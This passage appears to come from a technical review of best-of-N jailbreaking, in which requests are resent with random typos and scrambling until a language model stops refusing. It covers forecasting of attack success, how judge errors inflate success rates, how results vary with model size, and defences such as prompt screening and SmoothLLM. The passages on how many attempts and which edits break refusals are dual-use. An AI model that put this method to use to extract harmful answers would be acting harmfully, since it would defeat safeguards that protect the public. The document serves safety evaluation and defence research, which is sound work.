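The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, which fails if the evaluator saves effort by sampling several responses to each variant. Repeated samples of a few variants are less likely to include a success than the same number of new variants, so treating them as independent would underestimate the chance of success for someone who keeps sending new variants. If a provider suspends accounts after repeated refusals, the formulas would instead overestimate the chance of success, because attempts after the suspension cannot succeed.

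Real usage data can include many attempts at some requests and few at others. SABER can use each request's own number of attempts in the likelihood, but its forecasts become less accurate. In one test on GPT-4.1 mini, with an average of 50 attempts per request, SABER predicted a rate of 78% for random edits at 200 attempts, while the true rate was 83%.

A forecast also applies only to requests like those in the sample. SABER's mean error rose from 1.7 points with a sample of 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Biroli fitted the five parameters to half of the AdvBench requests and predicted the other half fairly well with the stricter labels. Both tests used requests chosen at random from a single benchmark, so they provide little evidence about a different mix of topics. The forecast also depends on the judge, so grading mistakes can carry over into it. For random edits on Llama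 3.1 8B, SABER's α was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with the other.

The assumed shape of the distribution matters most for the hardest requests, where a small sample has the least data. In the earlier log-normal example for Qwen 2.5 7B, roughly 0.3% of requests are still refused after 10,000 attempts. A power law through the shares still refused after 100 and 1,000 attempts predicts 1.3%. That is about four times as many refused requests, although the predicted success rates differ by only one percentage point.

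The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of SABER's 12 tests. One of the other three, random edits on GPT-4.1 mini with the language model judge, also had the largest forecast error, at six points. The check can only compare the distribution with the counts in the sample. With 100 attempts per request, most requests with p below 0.1% have no successes at all, so the data can't distinguish a p of one in 2,000 from one in a million.

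## How grading errors grow with the number of attempts

Grading mistakes matter most for the hardest requests, because real successes there are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful. With one response per request, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate. But after 1,000 attempts at a request the model never answers, the judge has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one response, and the request then counts as a success.

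If f is the chance that the judge flags a harmless response, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

This is the formula for repeated attempts with f in place of p, so false successes produce the same kind of curve as real ones.

| Attempts | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
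| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

Missed harm does less damage. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the share of responses that a judge flags as

tp + f(1 − p),

where t is the share of harmful responses that it catches. If t is one half, a success takes about twice as many attempts to show up, but it still shows up eventually. The f term stays even when p is zero. For requests with p well below f, the curve therefore mostly measures the judge, and those are the requests that decide the result after many attempts.

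The judge's false-positive rate, f, has to be about one in a million to keep the chance of a false success below 1% over 10,000 attempts. Confirming that rate would take around three million harmless responses with no false flags. Real validation sets are much smaller. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on sets of 400 and 330 responses. Even the best judge, JADES, wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless responses in the first set and 3.9% in the second. These responses came from elaborate attacks, and the second set left out refusals, so they were probably harder to grade than the plain refusals that make up most of a best-of-N run.

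A judge with high overall accuracy can still be wrong about many of the responses it flags. In the second set, where only 73 of the 330 responses were harmful, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right 85.5% of the time, while a judge that flagged nothing would have been right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge's published scores imply that it flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly.

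### How far two judges agree

Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. They agreed on 89.1%. But both called most responses refusals, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

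The judges agreed much less about compliance, the label that matters most in a repeated test. Of the 2,915 responses that Haiku labelled as compliance, the Llama judge labelled 1,417 as compliance, 558 as partial and 940 as refusals. Llama labelled only six responses as compliance that Haiku labelled as refusals. This imbalance suggests different standards more than random errors.

When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Dropping the disputed responses also removes borderline answers where the model's behaviour really varied, so the difference doesn't measure judge noise alone.

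Haiku did make some random errors, though, giving different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. For Qwen, this noise caused some of the flips at temperature 0. Unless a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, every attempt adds a new chance of error, even if the model repeats the same refusal word for word.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which isn't true when a judge makes them consistently on the same requests. Suppose a judge has an average f of 0.1%, but all of its mistakes fall on a tenth of the requests, where f is 1%. After 1,000 attempts, nearly all of those requests have a false success and the rest have none. The false success rate is about 10%, while the formula predicts 63%. The formula with an average f therefore gives an upper limit, and finding the true figure requires error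 rates for individual requests.

### A human check on two judges

Biroli provides the best evidence on how a judge affects a run with many attempts. The main judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of the responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, while the stricter HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same responses. To check both judges, Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand in a blind audit, counting a response as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even partially or in a degraded form. The audited responses came from the run with 10,000 variants per request, and the table leaves out 37 that Biroli was unsure about.

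| Flagged by | Responses in the run | Harmful, according to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Main judge only, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Main judge only, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Stricter judge only | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After weighting each group by its size, Biroli agreed with 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. These counts imply that the main judge wrongly flagged just under 4% of harmless responses and the stricter one about 0.06%. Even 0.06% is too high for a long run, because if the mistakes were independent and evenly spread, the stricter judge would record a false success for about 45% of unanswered requests within 1,000 attempts.

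The last row shows that the stricter judge isn't simply the more accurate one. Three of the 96 sampled responses that neither judge flagged were harmful. Because that group is so large, this implies that both judges missed about 120,000 harmful responses, while at least one of them caught about 29,000. An estimate based on three cases is uncertain, but even the low end of its margin of error is about 40,000 missed. The true share of harmful responses could be from about 2% to 9%, so the main judge's overall rate of 4.4% may be roughly right even though most of its flags are wrong.

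The choice of judge also changed the final success rate. After 10,000 variants, the main judge had counted at least 90 successes for each of the 400 requests. The stricter judge counted at least one success for 395 requests, and both judges agreed on a successful variant for 361.

The fitted difficulty of the requests moved much further. This table gives the chance of success per attempt for a typical request, calculated from Biroli's fitted averages:

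| Labels | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Stricter judge | 0.15% | 0.23% |
| Both judges agree | 0.05% | 0.12% |

Switching from the main judge to the stricter one was enough to change which model looked easier to attack, from the 3B model to the 7B model. Neither ranking shows which model is safer, because the noise strength differed. With the stricter judge, the spread of difficulty on the 3B model also roughly doubled, and the correlation between a request's basic difficulty and its sensitivity to edits changed from positive to negative.

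Conclusions about the shape of the results held up better. With all three sets of labels, difficulty still followed roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the five-parameter fit forecast well. Steering the noise along the probe's direction also still worked. With the stricter judge, a small move in one direction lowered the harmful rate from 0.73% to 0.14%, and a larger move in the other direction raised it to 1.8%.

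The audit covers one small model with noise in its embeddings, so the 14% and 79% may not apply to typed edits.

### Manual review and false plateaus

In the best-of-N experiment, Hughes and colleagues filtered out common kinds of false flag before people reviewed the rest. The filters required a response to have more than 50 words and to differ from the request by more than eight. The length rule also caught most replies in other languages, which tended to be short. (It would miss a harmful answer of 40 words, so the filters can cause undercounting as well.)

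Each run stopped at its first flag, so the manual review covered at most 159 responses per model, even if the model had produced over a million. The review couldn't correct the judge's misses because nobody read the responses the judge hadn't flagged.

But stopping at the first flag also meant that a request got no further attempts if the reviewers rejected its flag. The chance that the first flag is genuine is

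tp / [tp + f(1 − p)].

With t = 1 and f = 0.1%, this is 91% for a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, 50% for a 0.1% chance and 9% for a 0.01% chance. More attempts can't raise these figures, because the run has already ended. The success curve therefore levels off below 100%, and it levels off lowest for the hardest requests.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large numbers of attempts to this. Someone who didn't know about the corrections might conclude that the models would never comply with some requests. Resuming the run after each rejected flag would remove the false plateau.

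The reviewers accepted incomplete information because they reasoned that small fragments could still help with later misuse. The published rates therefore measure how often a model revealed something relevant, whether or not the answer was usable.

### Answers that don't help

Some replies to edited prompts are hard to grade. A model may answer a scrambled request with scrambled text. Hughes and colleagues saw this when they reused successful answers as examples in another attack. Many of those answers kept the odd formatting, so GPT-4o mini had to rewrite them in plain English first. A judge could miss the harm in such text, or could mark a nonsensical reply as harmful because it contains a few alarming words.

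Biroli found that two judges disagreed widely about some unusual variants. For about 1% of the variants in one experiment, the activation at the end of the prompt was more than 20 times its normal length. The main judge flagged 65% of the responses to these variants, and the stricter judge flagged 0.4%.

A model may also answer a different question from the one asked. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English. Across three models, a search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these translated requests as successes, while a judge that also considered the content counted 2.7%. Although translation isn't a surface edit, scrambling a request can cause the same mistake, because the model may treat it as a puzzle to decode. The judge should therefore see the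 original request, since it might misread the edited one as the model did.

Other replies address the right question but are too vague to be useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed a scoring method for this problem in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model first decides whether the response is a refusal, and a response with no specific information that would help the user counts as one. It then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the response is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores

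(s + c − 2) / 8.

A very specific but completely unconvincing answer gets 5 for specificity and 1 for convincingness, which gives a score of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so this answer would fail, while ratings of 4 and 3 would pass with 0.625.

They applied this rubric, with Qwen3 30B as the judge, to an older model, Llama 2 7B. In single responses to 50 unedited requests, none of their three judges found a success. They then collected 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8 and counted the requests with at least one success:

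- 100% with the search for refusal phrases;
- 80% with a classifier trained on human preferences;
- 50% with the StrongREJECT rubric;
- about 42% in an informal check by one of the team.

The phrase search had looked fine on single responses. A 4% chance of a flag per response would be enough to explain the change. It leaves about a one in eight chance of no flags in 50 single responses, but a 98% chance of at least one in 100 responses to the same request. Some of the flagged responses were incoherent text with a few words from the request. (The team still has to verify the code that rescaled the rubric's ratings, so the 50% is provisional.)

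Mu's comparison supports the more structured approach. The StrongREJECT rubric matched human labels on 89.5% and 93.0% of responses in the two sets, second only to JADES, which matched 92.3% and 95.2%. JADES splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one. The team behind JADES also created the first set, which might favour JADES, but JADES did best on the second set too. Both Mu and Nguyen et al. used different judge models from the original StrongREJECT, so its validation doesn't automatically apply to their results.

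None of these scores establishes that an answer would work, because a response can be specific and convincing but wrong. Accuracy hardly matters for some other harms, such as a threatening letter, where the text itself is harmful. Biroli also limited responses to 96 tokens, which may be enough to show that a model has begun to comply but is too short for most detailed instructions.

### What to report about the judge

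Nguyen and colleagues recommend that papers record the judge's exact version, instructions, settings and score threshold, and define success as a lack of refusal, a policy violation or useful help. Papers should also make clear whether a percentage counts responses or requests with at least one success. For repeated tests of edited prompts, a few more details are needed to interpret the result:

- whether the judge saw the original request or the edited one;
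- the false-positive rate on replies to edited prompts, by request if possible, and the number of human labels behind it;
- how many first flags people checked and rejected, and whether the run continued afterwards;
- how many harmful responses people found in a random sample that the judge had passed;
- the success rate at each number of attempts with a second judge.

The grader's false-positive rate needs to be well below one divided by the number of attempts per request. Otherwise, someone should read at least one flagged response for each request counted as a success.

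## Whether larger and more capable models are less sensitive

Greater capability could make a model's refusals either less or more sensitive to typos and random character changes. A more capable model may recognize a harmful request despite a typo and refuse it as it would the clean version. But it can also understand badly corrupted text that a weaker model can't, so a larger share of random edits leave a request it could answer.

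Both can be true at once, because a harmful answer to an edited request takes two steps. The model has to understand the variant, with probability u, and then comply with it, with probability c. The per-attempt probability is

p = u × c.

Suppose a small model can interpret 40% of the variants of some request and complies with 5% of those. A large model can interpret 95% and complies with 3% of those. The large model refuses a larger share of the variants it can interpret, but it complies with 2.9% of all variants, compared with 2% for the small model. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 94% for the large model and 87% for the small one.

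This effect is limited because u can't exceed 100%. Once a model understands nearly every variant, only a change in c can make much difference.

### Reading scrambled text

The main older evidence on comprehension comes from 2023. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, took 418 sentences from news too recent for the models to have memorized, scrambled the letters inside the words and asked models to restore the original. They scored the results by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

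recovery rate = 1 − (distance from the original after restoring) / (distance before restoring).

A perfect restoration scores 100%, and a negative score means the model's version was further from the original than the scrambled text was. The scores in the table are for prompts that included three worked examples.

| Model | First and last letters kept | All letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | below 0 |
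| Llama 2 13B | 44% | below 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 75% | below 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% |

Among the Llama 2 base models, comprehension of the milder scrambling rose steeply with size. The chat versions, which have safety training, did worse, at 2%, 26% and 43%.

A low score could also mean that a model didn't follow the instruction to restore the text. Cao and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which models answered multiple-choice questions about a scrambled passage. GPT-4 was more accurate with the readable passage than with a passage of random letters, and it kept 88% of that gain when every word was fully scrambled.

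Training on scrambled text can also make a model better at reading it. After training on encyclopedia text in which some words were scrambled, Llama 2 13B restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon 180B, a model almost 14 times its size. Two models of the same size may therefore understand edited requests very differently, depending on how much garbled text they saw in training.

The best-of-N experiment used edits light enough for people to read, so the leading models of 2024 could probably read most of the variants too. If so, getting better at reading altered text would add little to their risk. It could matter more for small models, or for much heavier edits.

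Newer models still struggle with heavy edits on some tasks. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested Qwen3 30B on mathematical word problems with its reasoning mode switched off. Accuracy fell from 94.1% on clean problems to 48.2% at the lightest of four typo settings and 1.1% at the heaviest. These figures probably understate how many edited requests the model would understand, because one misread word can lead to a wrong answer on a mathematical problem, while a few legible words may be enough to convey a harmful request.

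### Typos on ordinary tasks

Several studies compare models of different sizes on harmless tasks. They provide evidence about u but not c, because the models have nothing to refuse.

In their multilingual typo study, Zhao and colleagues compared three sizes of chat model from each of three families, with a typo in about one word in ten. The table gives the relative drop in average score, with the approximate points lost in brackets.

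| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

In both the Gemma and OLMo families, the smallest and largest models lost almost the same number of points. The larger models look much more robust by relative drop, mainly because they start from a higher score. Neither measure is clearly the right one. A weak model that often guesses has fewer correct answers to lose, which makes its loss in points look small.

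Models usually get safety training together with instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model. In the same study, instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the drop caused by typos.

*FLUKE* (2025) included a much larger model, testing Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B on edited mathematical problems. It measured how often the edits affected the results, so lower scores are better. The scores were 10%, 2% and 2% for spelling, 11%, 2% and 5% for capitalization, and 5%, 1% and 5% for punctuation. Scores improved from 8B to 70B. The worse capitalization and punctuation scores at 405B may be due to chance, because all the scores are whole percentages, which suggests only about 100 problems per edit.

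*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* tests each model only on questions that it answers correctly when they contain no typos, so every model starts with the same score. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones as the number of misspelled tokens rose to 16.

Model size is a poor predictor of robustness to typos across model families. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025), the largest mT5 model (13B) was the most robust to real typos and the smallest (300M) was the least. But Falcon and BLOOM lost 3.7% and 4.3% of their performance despite their larger sizes, while the mT5 models lost 2.3% on average. The paper suggests that mT5's larger training set is the main reason.

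Larger models generally understand misspelled text better than smaller ones in the same family, but the gain is uneven and depends on how it is measured.

### Three ways to measure sensitivity

With refusals, even the question of which model is more sensitive can have several answers. Sensitivity might mean

- the flip rate, or how often the outcome changes between the clean request and one edited variant;
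- the spread across variants, or how much the chance of a harmful answer depends on which edit the model receives;
- the growth with N, or how far the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts.

Three imaginary models show how much these can differ. Model A refuses every unedited request but answers all edited variants of one request in ten. Model B also refuses every unedited request, but it answers the same 2% of each request's variants every time. Model C has a 3% chance of answering any request on any attempt, edited or not.

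| Model | Flip rate | Gap between best and worst variant | ASR@1 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | none | 10% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 100 points | 2% | 87% |
| C | 6% | none | 3% | 95% |

Model A is the most sensitive by flip rate, Model B by spread, and Model C by growth in success rate. But Model C's success rate grows only because of decoding randomness, so the model isn't sensitive to edits at all.

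Larsen's results for real models similarly show that a high refusal rate doesn't imply stable refusals, although the prompts were unedited and the variation came from decoding. Qwen3 8B refused the most (92.5% of responses) but also had the largest share of prompts with mixed labels. Gemma 3 12B refused the least (78.5%) and had the smallest share.

The ranking can also depend on how much the responses to a prompt must differ before it counts. Llama 3.1 8B had slightly more prompts with mixed labels than Qwen 2.5 7B. But fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed on 10.4% of prompts for Llama, compared with 12.0% for Qwen. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

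### Refusals within one family

Hughes and colleagues' best-of-N experiment included two pairs of larger and smaller models, GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In both pairs, the smaller model gave harmful answers to more requests at every reported number of attempts. It also did so when the requests were written in images, at rates of 67% for GPT-4o mini against 56% for GPT-4o, and 46% for Flash against 25% for Pro. With spoken requests, the rates were 71% for Flash and 59% for Pro.

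The relationship between model size and growth with N is less consistent. Between 50 and 10,000 text attempts, the success rate rose by 47 percentage points for GPT-4o and 40 for GPT-4o mini, which rose less partly because its rate came close to 100%. In the Gemini pair, the smaller model rose more, with Flash gaining 51 points and Pro 42.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, because neither company has published the sizes of these models or the full details of their safety training, and a company may train its cheaper model differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also resisted better than Claude 3 Opus, but those two are even harder to compare because they belong to different generations.

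In SORRY-Bench, misspellings had a smaller effect on Llama 3 70B than on Llama 3 8B, but the 70B model still answered more of the misspelled unsafe requests (36% against 30%).

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested the widest range of model sizes. Its main attacks were far stronger than typos because they used an automated search to find a short string to add to the prompt. Most tests used classifiers without safety training, built from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. On film reviews, the search-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. A simpler attack, which added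 random tokens, had similarly mixed results on the Pythia models.

The effect of size was more consistent for refusals. Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen 2.5 chat models from 0.5B to 14B and found that refusals became harder to break with each step up in size. They counted only requests that the model had refused before the attack, because it might have complied with the others anyway. The models were therefore tested on different sets of requests, since the smallest had refused about 56% of the requests and the largest 98%. If the requests that the smallest model answered without an attack were also harder to refuse, the largest model did better on a harder test.

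The team attributes this to the chat models' safety training and to larger models learning more from each training example. If so, size might help mainly by making safety training more effective, which would fit the mixed results for classifiers that had none. But Alibaba hasn't published the details of that training, so outsiders can't confirm that it was the same for every model size.

Biroli compared two of the same chat models by adding random noise to their embeddings. The effective barrier is the difficulty measure E = −ln p, so a higher barrier means a safer request. The table gives the fitted average and spread of the barriers, and the approximate success rates they imply if the barriers follow a bell curve.

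| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average barrier | 3.07 | 4.40 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Chance per attempt, typical request | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| ASR@1 | 5% | 5% |
| ASR@100 | 97% | 63% |

The 7B model looks safer than the 3B model on a typical request, but requests vary more in difficulty for the 7B model, and a few very easy ones raise its ASR@1 to the 3B model's level. Testing each request once would therefore show no difference between the two. By 100 attempts, those easy requests have already succeeded, and the hard ones keep the 7B model's rate much lower than the 3B model's.

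Biroli describes the 7B model as both safer at baseline and less susceptible to the attack, but the experiment can't establish that. Both typical success rates fall inside the range of 1% to 5% that Biroli aimed for when setting each model's noise strength, so the gap between the barriers may only reflect where the tuning happened to stop. (The stricter judge also reversed the order.)

Comparing two versions of a model at the same size suggests that training matters a great deal. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B had an average barrier of 0.72, which corresponds to giving a harmful answer to a typical request about half the time. The chat version did so 1.2% of the time. The noise settings and the main judge's many false flags make the exact ratio between these rates unreliable, but the gap is far wider than the one between the 3B and 7B chat models.

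The evidence on refusals from comparisons within model families therefore leans towards larger models being less sensitive. It is fairly weak evidence that size itself is the cause, because none of these comparisons holds safety training constant.

### Different families and reasoning models

Comparisons across model families are weaker evidence still. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models. This suggests larger models are more robust, but with only seven models the correlation would need to be about −0.79 to be statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B and 18.4% on Llama 3.1 8B, but 62.0% on Mistral 7B. The difference between Mistral 7B and the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B was much larger than the difference between the two Llama models.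 The attacks also included role play, so the results aren't specific to surface edits.

The most recent models seem less sensitive than small open ones. Latif and colleagues averaged results across six writing styles and found that the styles raised the answer rate much more for Qwen 2.5 1.5B than for the recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. But these models differ in age, developer and safety training as well as size, so size may not explain the result.

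Size comparisons among reasoning models have a similar problem. *ASCII Attack* (2026) tested whether larger models in a family refuse more often, using 1.5B, 32B and 70B distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. The two smaller versions started from Qwen models and the largest from a Llama model, so they differ in more than size. The paper acknowledges that comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

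Changing how long a single model reasons makes the effect of reasoning easier to isolate, because the model's size and safety training stay the same. Zaremba and colleagues did this with the o1 family and found that more reasoning made most attacks less successful.

A model that reasons through a garbled request may restore the original wording, which raises u, but it may also recognize the restored request as harmful, which lowers c. Published tests that send the same typed edits to one model with reasoning on and off are hard to find, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

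### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would compare models of perhaps five sizes from one family, with the same architecture, tokenizer and pretraining data. The shared tokenizer matters because it would split each misspelled word into the same tokens for every model.

Equal safety training is harder to define. Larger models will probably learn more from the same safety examples and refuse more unedited requests. The experiment therefore needs two versions. The first would give all sizes the same examples and measure the total effect of size. The second would adjust the amount of training until all sizes refuse unedited requests equally often, so that any remaining difference would come from how the models respond to edits.

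Robustness may not increase steadily with model size, even when the models receive the same training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested 1B, 3B and 8B models that had learned to score text from the same 26 million comparisons. The 3B model was generally the most robust. The study measured scoring rather than refusals, but its result is a good reason to test more than two sizes.

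Every model should receive the same variants, at several strengths from a single typo to heavy scrambling. A test with five model sizes, 200 requests, 20 variants of each request and five responses to each variant would need 100,000 responses, plus repeated runs of the clean requests to measure decoding randomness. Those 100,000 responses are under 1% of the number Biroli collected for each of the two Qwen models. They would be enough to estimate the flip rate and the spread across variants for every size, as well as growth up to about 20 attempts with a new variant each time.

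The experimenter also has to check whether each model understands the edited text. A model asked to restore a harmful request to its original wording might refuse, which would look like a failure to understand. It is safer to apply the same edits to harmless requests of similar length and vocabulary and measure how often the model restores or answers them correctly. This rate is an estimate of u, and dividing p by u gives c.

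Those harmless requests would also show whether a small model looks robust only because it refuses every garbled message. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen3.5 models of 2B, 4B and 9B, which labeled posts as hateful or normal after text supporting the wrong label was added. The smallest model kept the highest accuracy, but only because it called nearly everything hateful. In one test it was right about 80% of hateful posts and 5% of normal ones.

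If c falls with size in both versions of the experiment, larger models are better at recognizing harmful requests despite the edits. If c stays the same while u rises, larger models would give a greater number of harmful answers to heavily edited requests, but about the same number to lightly edited ones, which models of every size can read.

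## What reduces sensitivity to surface edits

Most defences lower the per-attempt probability, p. This delays success over many attempts but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of a harmful answer per attempt, and a defence divides that by 100. The chance of at least one harmful answer becomes:

| Attempts | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
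| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is about e^(−Np), so dividing p by c has the same effect as allowing only N/c attempts. If c is the same for every request, the success curve shifts right by a factor of c and keeps its shape. In Biroli's notation, the barrier E = −ln p rises by ln c. To prevent success altogether, a defence has to reduce p to exactly zero or limit the number of attempts.

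### Cleaning up or rewording the prompt

A normalizer puts all letters in the same case, removes stray symbols and corrects spelling before the model reads the prompt. If it worked perfectly, the model would receive the same clean text for every variant, and best-of-N would amount to resending the original request.

When Hughes and colleagues re-sent requests without editing them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely gave a harmful answer, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave one nearly half as often as it did for edited requests. Normalization that removed every edit would therefore have helped Claude far more than Gemini.

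Real normalizers would do less well. The simple clean-up in *Depth, Not Breadth* did not fix scrambled letters, and a spelling corrector built for keyboard slips may turn a scrambled word into the wrong one. Normalization can also damage harmless prompts, because capital letters matter in code and an unusual word may be a correctly spelled name. A developer could avoid this damage by giving the cleaned text only to a safety filter and the original to the model.

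A second language model could repair heavily corrupted text, or paraphrase the whole prompt, which would also remove odd layouts. But *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that an extra model adds a lot of computation and may itself need defending. Paraphrasing can also lose details the user wanted to keep.

A perplexity filter is another option. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

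perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln P(token)],

where n is the number of tokens and P(token) is each token's probability given the text before it. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* describes such filters as good at catching the strange strings that automated attacks produce, but less effective against other attacks. Scrambled requests would probably score high as well, but so would harmless messages from people typing in a hurry.

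### Screening by a second model

In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested a screening method on best-of-N prompts. A second model evaluates each prompt several times, reasoning step by step to judge whether it is dangerous or meant to trick the target model. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one. The system blocks the prompt if the total is positive, so two "yes" verdicts out of five are enough.

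The team used either Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five verdicts or Llama 3 8B with 25. Both setups blocked all 1,045 successful variants that Hughes and colleagues had published. The team also made its own variants and picked 1,000 that had drawn harmful answers from Llama 3 8B. Claude missed one of these, and Llama missed only two, even though it had answered all 1,000 when acting as an assistant.

Armstrong and colleagues expect the filter to make best-of-N about 500 times harder without changing the exponent of the power law. A factor of 500 corresponds to blocking 99.8% of variants, while the typical rate they give, 99.7%, corresponds to a factor of about 330. With a factor of 500, 10,000 attempts with the filter would achieve only as much as 20 without it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack's success rate after 10,000 attempts would fall from 78% to below 34%, the published estimate for 50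 attempts without the filter. Getting back to 78% would take five million attempts.

That forecast assumes the filter slows every request equally, but its misses seem to cluster. Across all the sets of edited prompts, the Claude filter missed seven variants, and three of them came from the same short request for racist abuse. In a set with ten random variants of every request, one variant of this request passed both filters. If one in ten is typical for this request, the filter would slow it by a factor of only 10, though a single miss is weak evidence. More verdicts won't always help, since all five of Claude's verdicts on one of the variants were wrong.

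This method requires five or 25 extra model calls per message, although 12 seemed to be enough for Llama. Screening the replies instead worked less well at first, blocking only 760 of 1,000, but it caught the replies to all three successful variants that the prompt filters had missed. Using both is therefore probably safer than using either alone.

### SmoothLLM and edits made on purpose

An older defence adds random edits instead of removing them. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, designed it against attacks that use an automated search to find a string of characters to add to a request. The defence works in four steps:

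1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Get the model's response to every copy.
3. Have a judge label each response as harmful or not.
4. Take a majority vote and return a random response that agrees with it.

This works because the optimized strings are fragile. On Vicuna and Llama 2, changing 10% of a string's characters could bring the attack's success rate below 1%. Even when the edits stop the attack less reliably, the vote makes up for it. If α is the chance that an edited copy gets a harmless response, the chance that at least half of the copies do is

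Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 to N,

for an even N. (C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.) With α = 80% and ten copies, the defence works 99.4% of the time.

Best-of-N variants don't depend on an exact string, so adding more random edits to one produces another random variant with about the same average chance of a harmful answer. The edits therefore may not help, and any protection has to come from the vote and the judge.

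Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer and the judge flags half of the harmful answers. The majority vote will almost always be harmless, so SmoothLLM will return one of the responses that the judge passed, and about 2.6% of those are harmful. If the system instead generated a single response and withheld it whenever the judge flagged it, 2.5% of attempts would succeed, so SmoothLLM uses ten times as much computation without any improvement. For a request that the model usually answers, SmoothLLM is worse than this simple check, because when the judge flags most of the responses, SmoothLLM returns one of the flagged ones.

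Robey and colleagues report that the added typos also slightly reduce performance on harmless tasks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) treats the trade-off as unfavourable and proposes edits that preserve meaning instead.

The mathematical guarantee for SmoothLLM also assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters in the string have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by using observed success rates, but it covers only models with 7 billion parameters.

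### Training on edited prompts

Developers can also make the model itself less sensitive. The simplest way is to edit harmful requests at random and train the model to refuse every variant. The training data should include edited harmless requests with normal answers, or the model may learn to refuse anything with typos.

A consistency objective instead trains the model to respond to a clean prompt and its edited version in the same way. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

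total loss = usual loss + λ × D(clean, edited),

where D measures how far the model's predictions for the two prompts differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Qi and colleagues used to compare chat models with base models.

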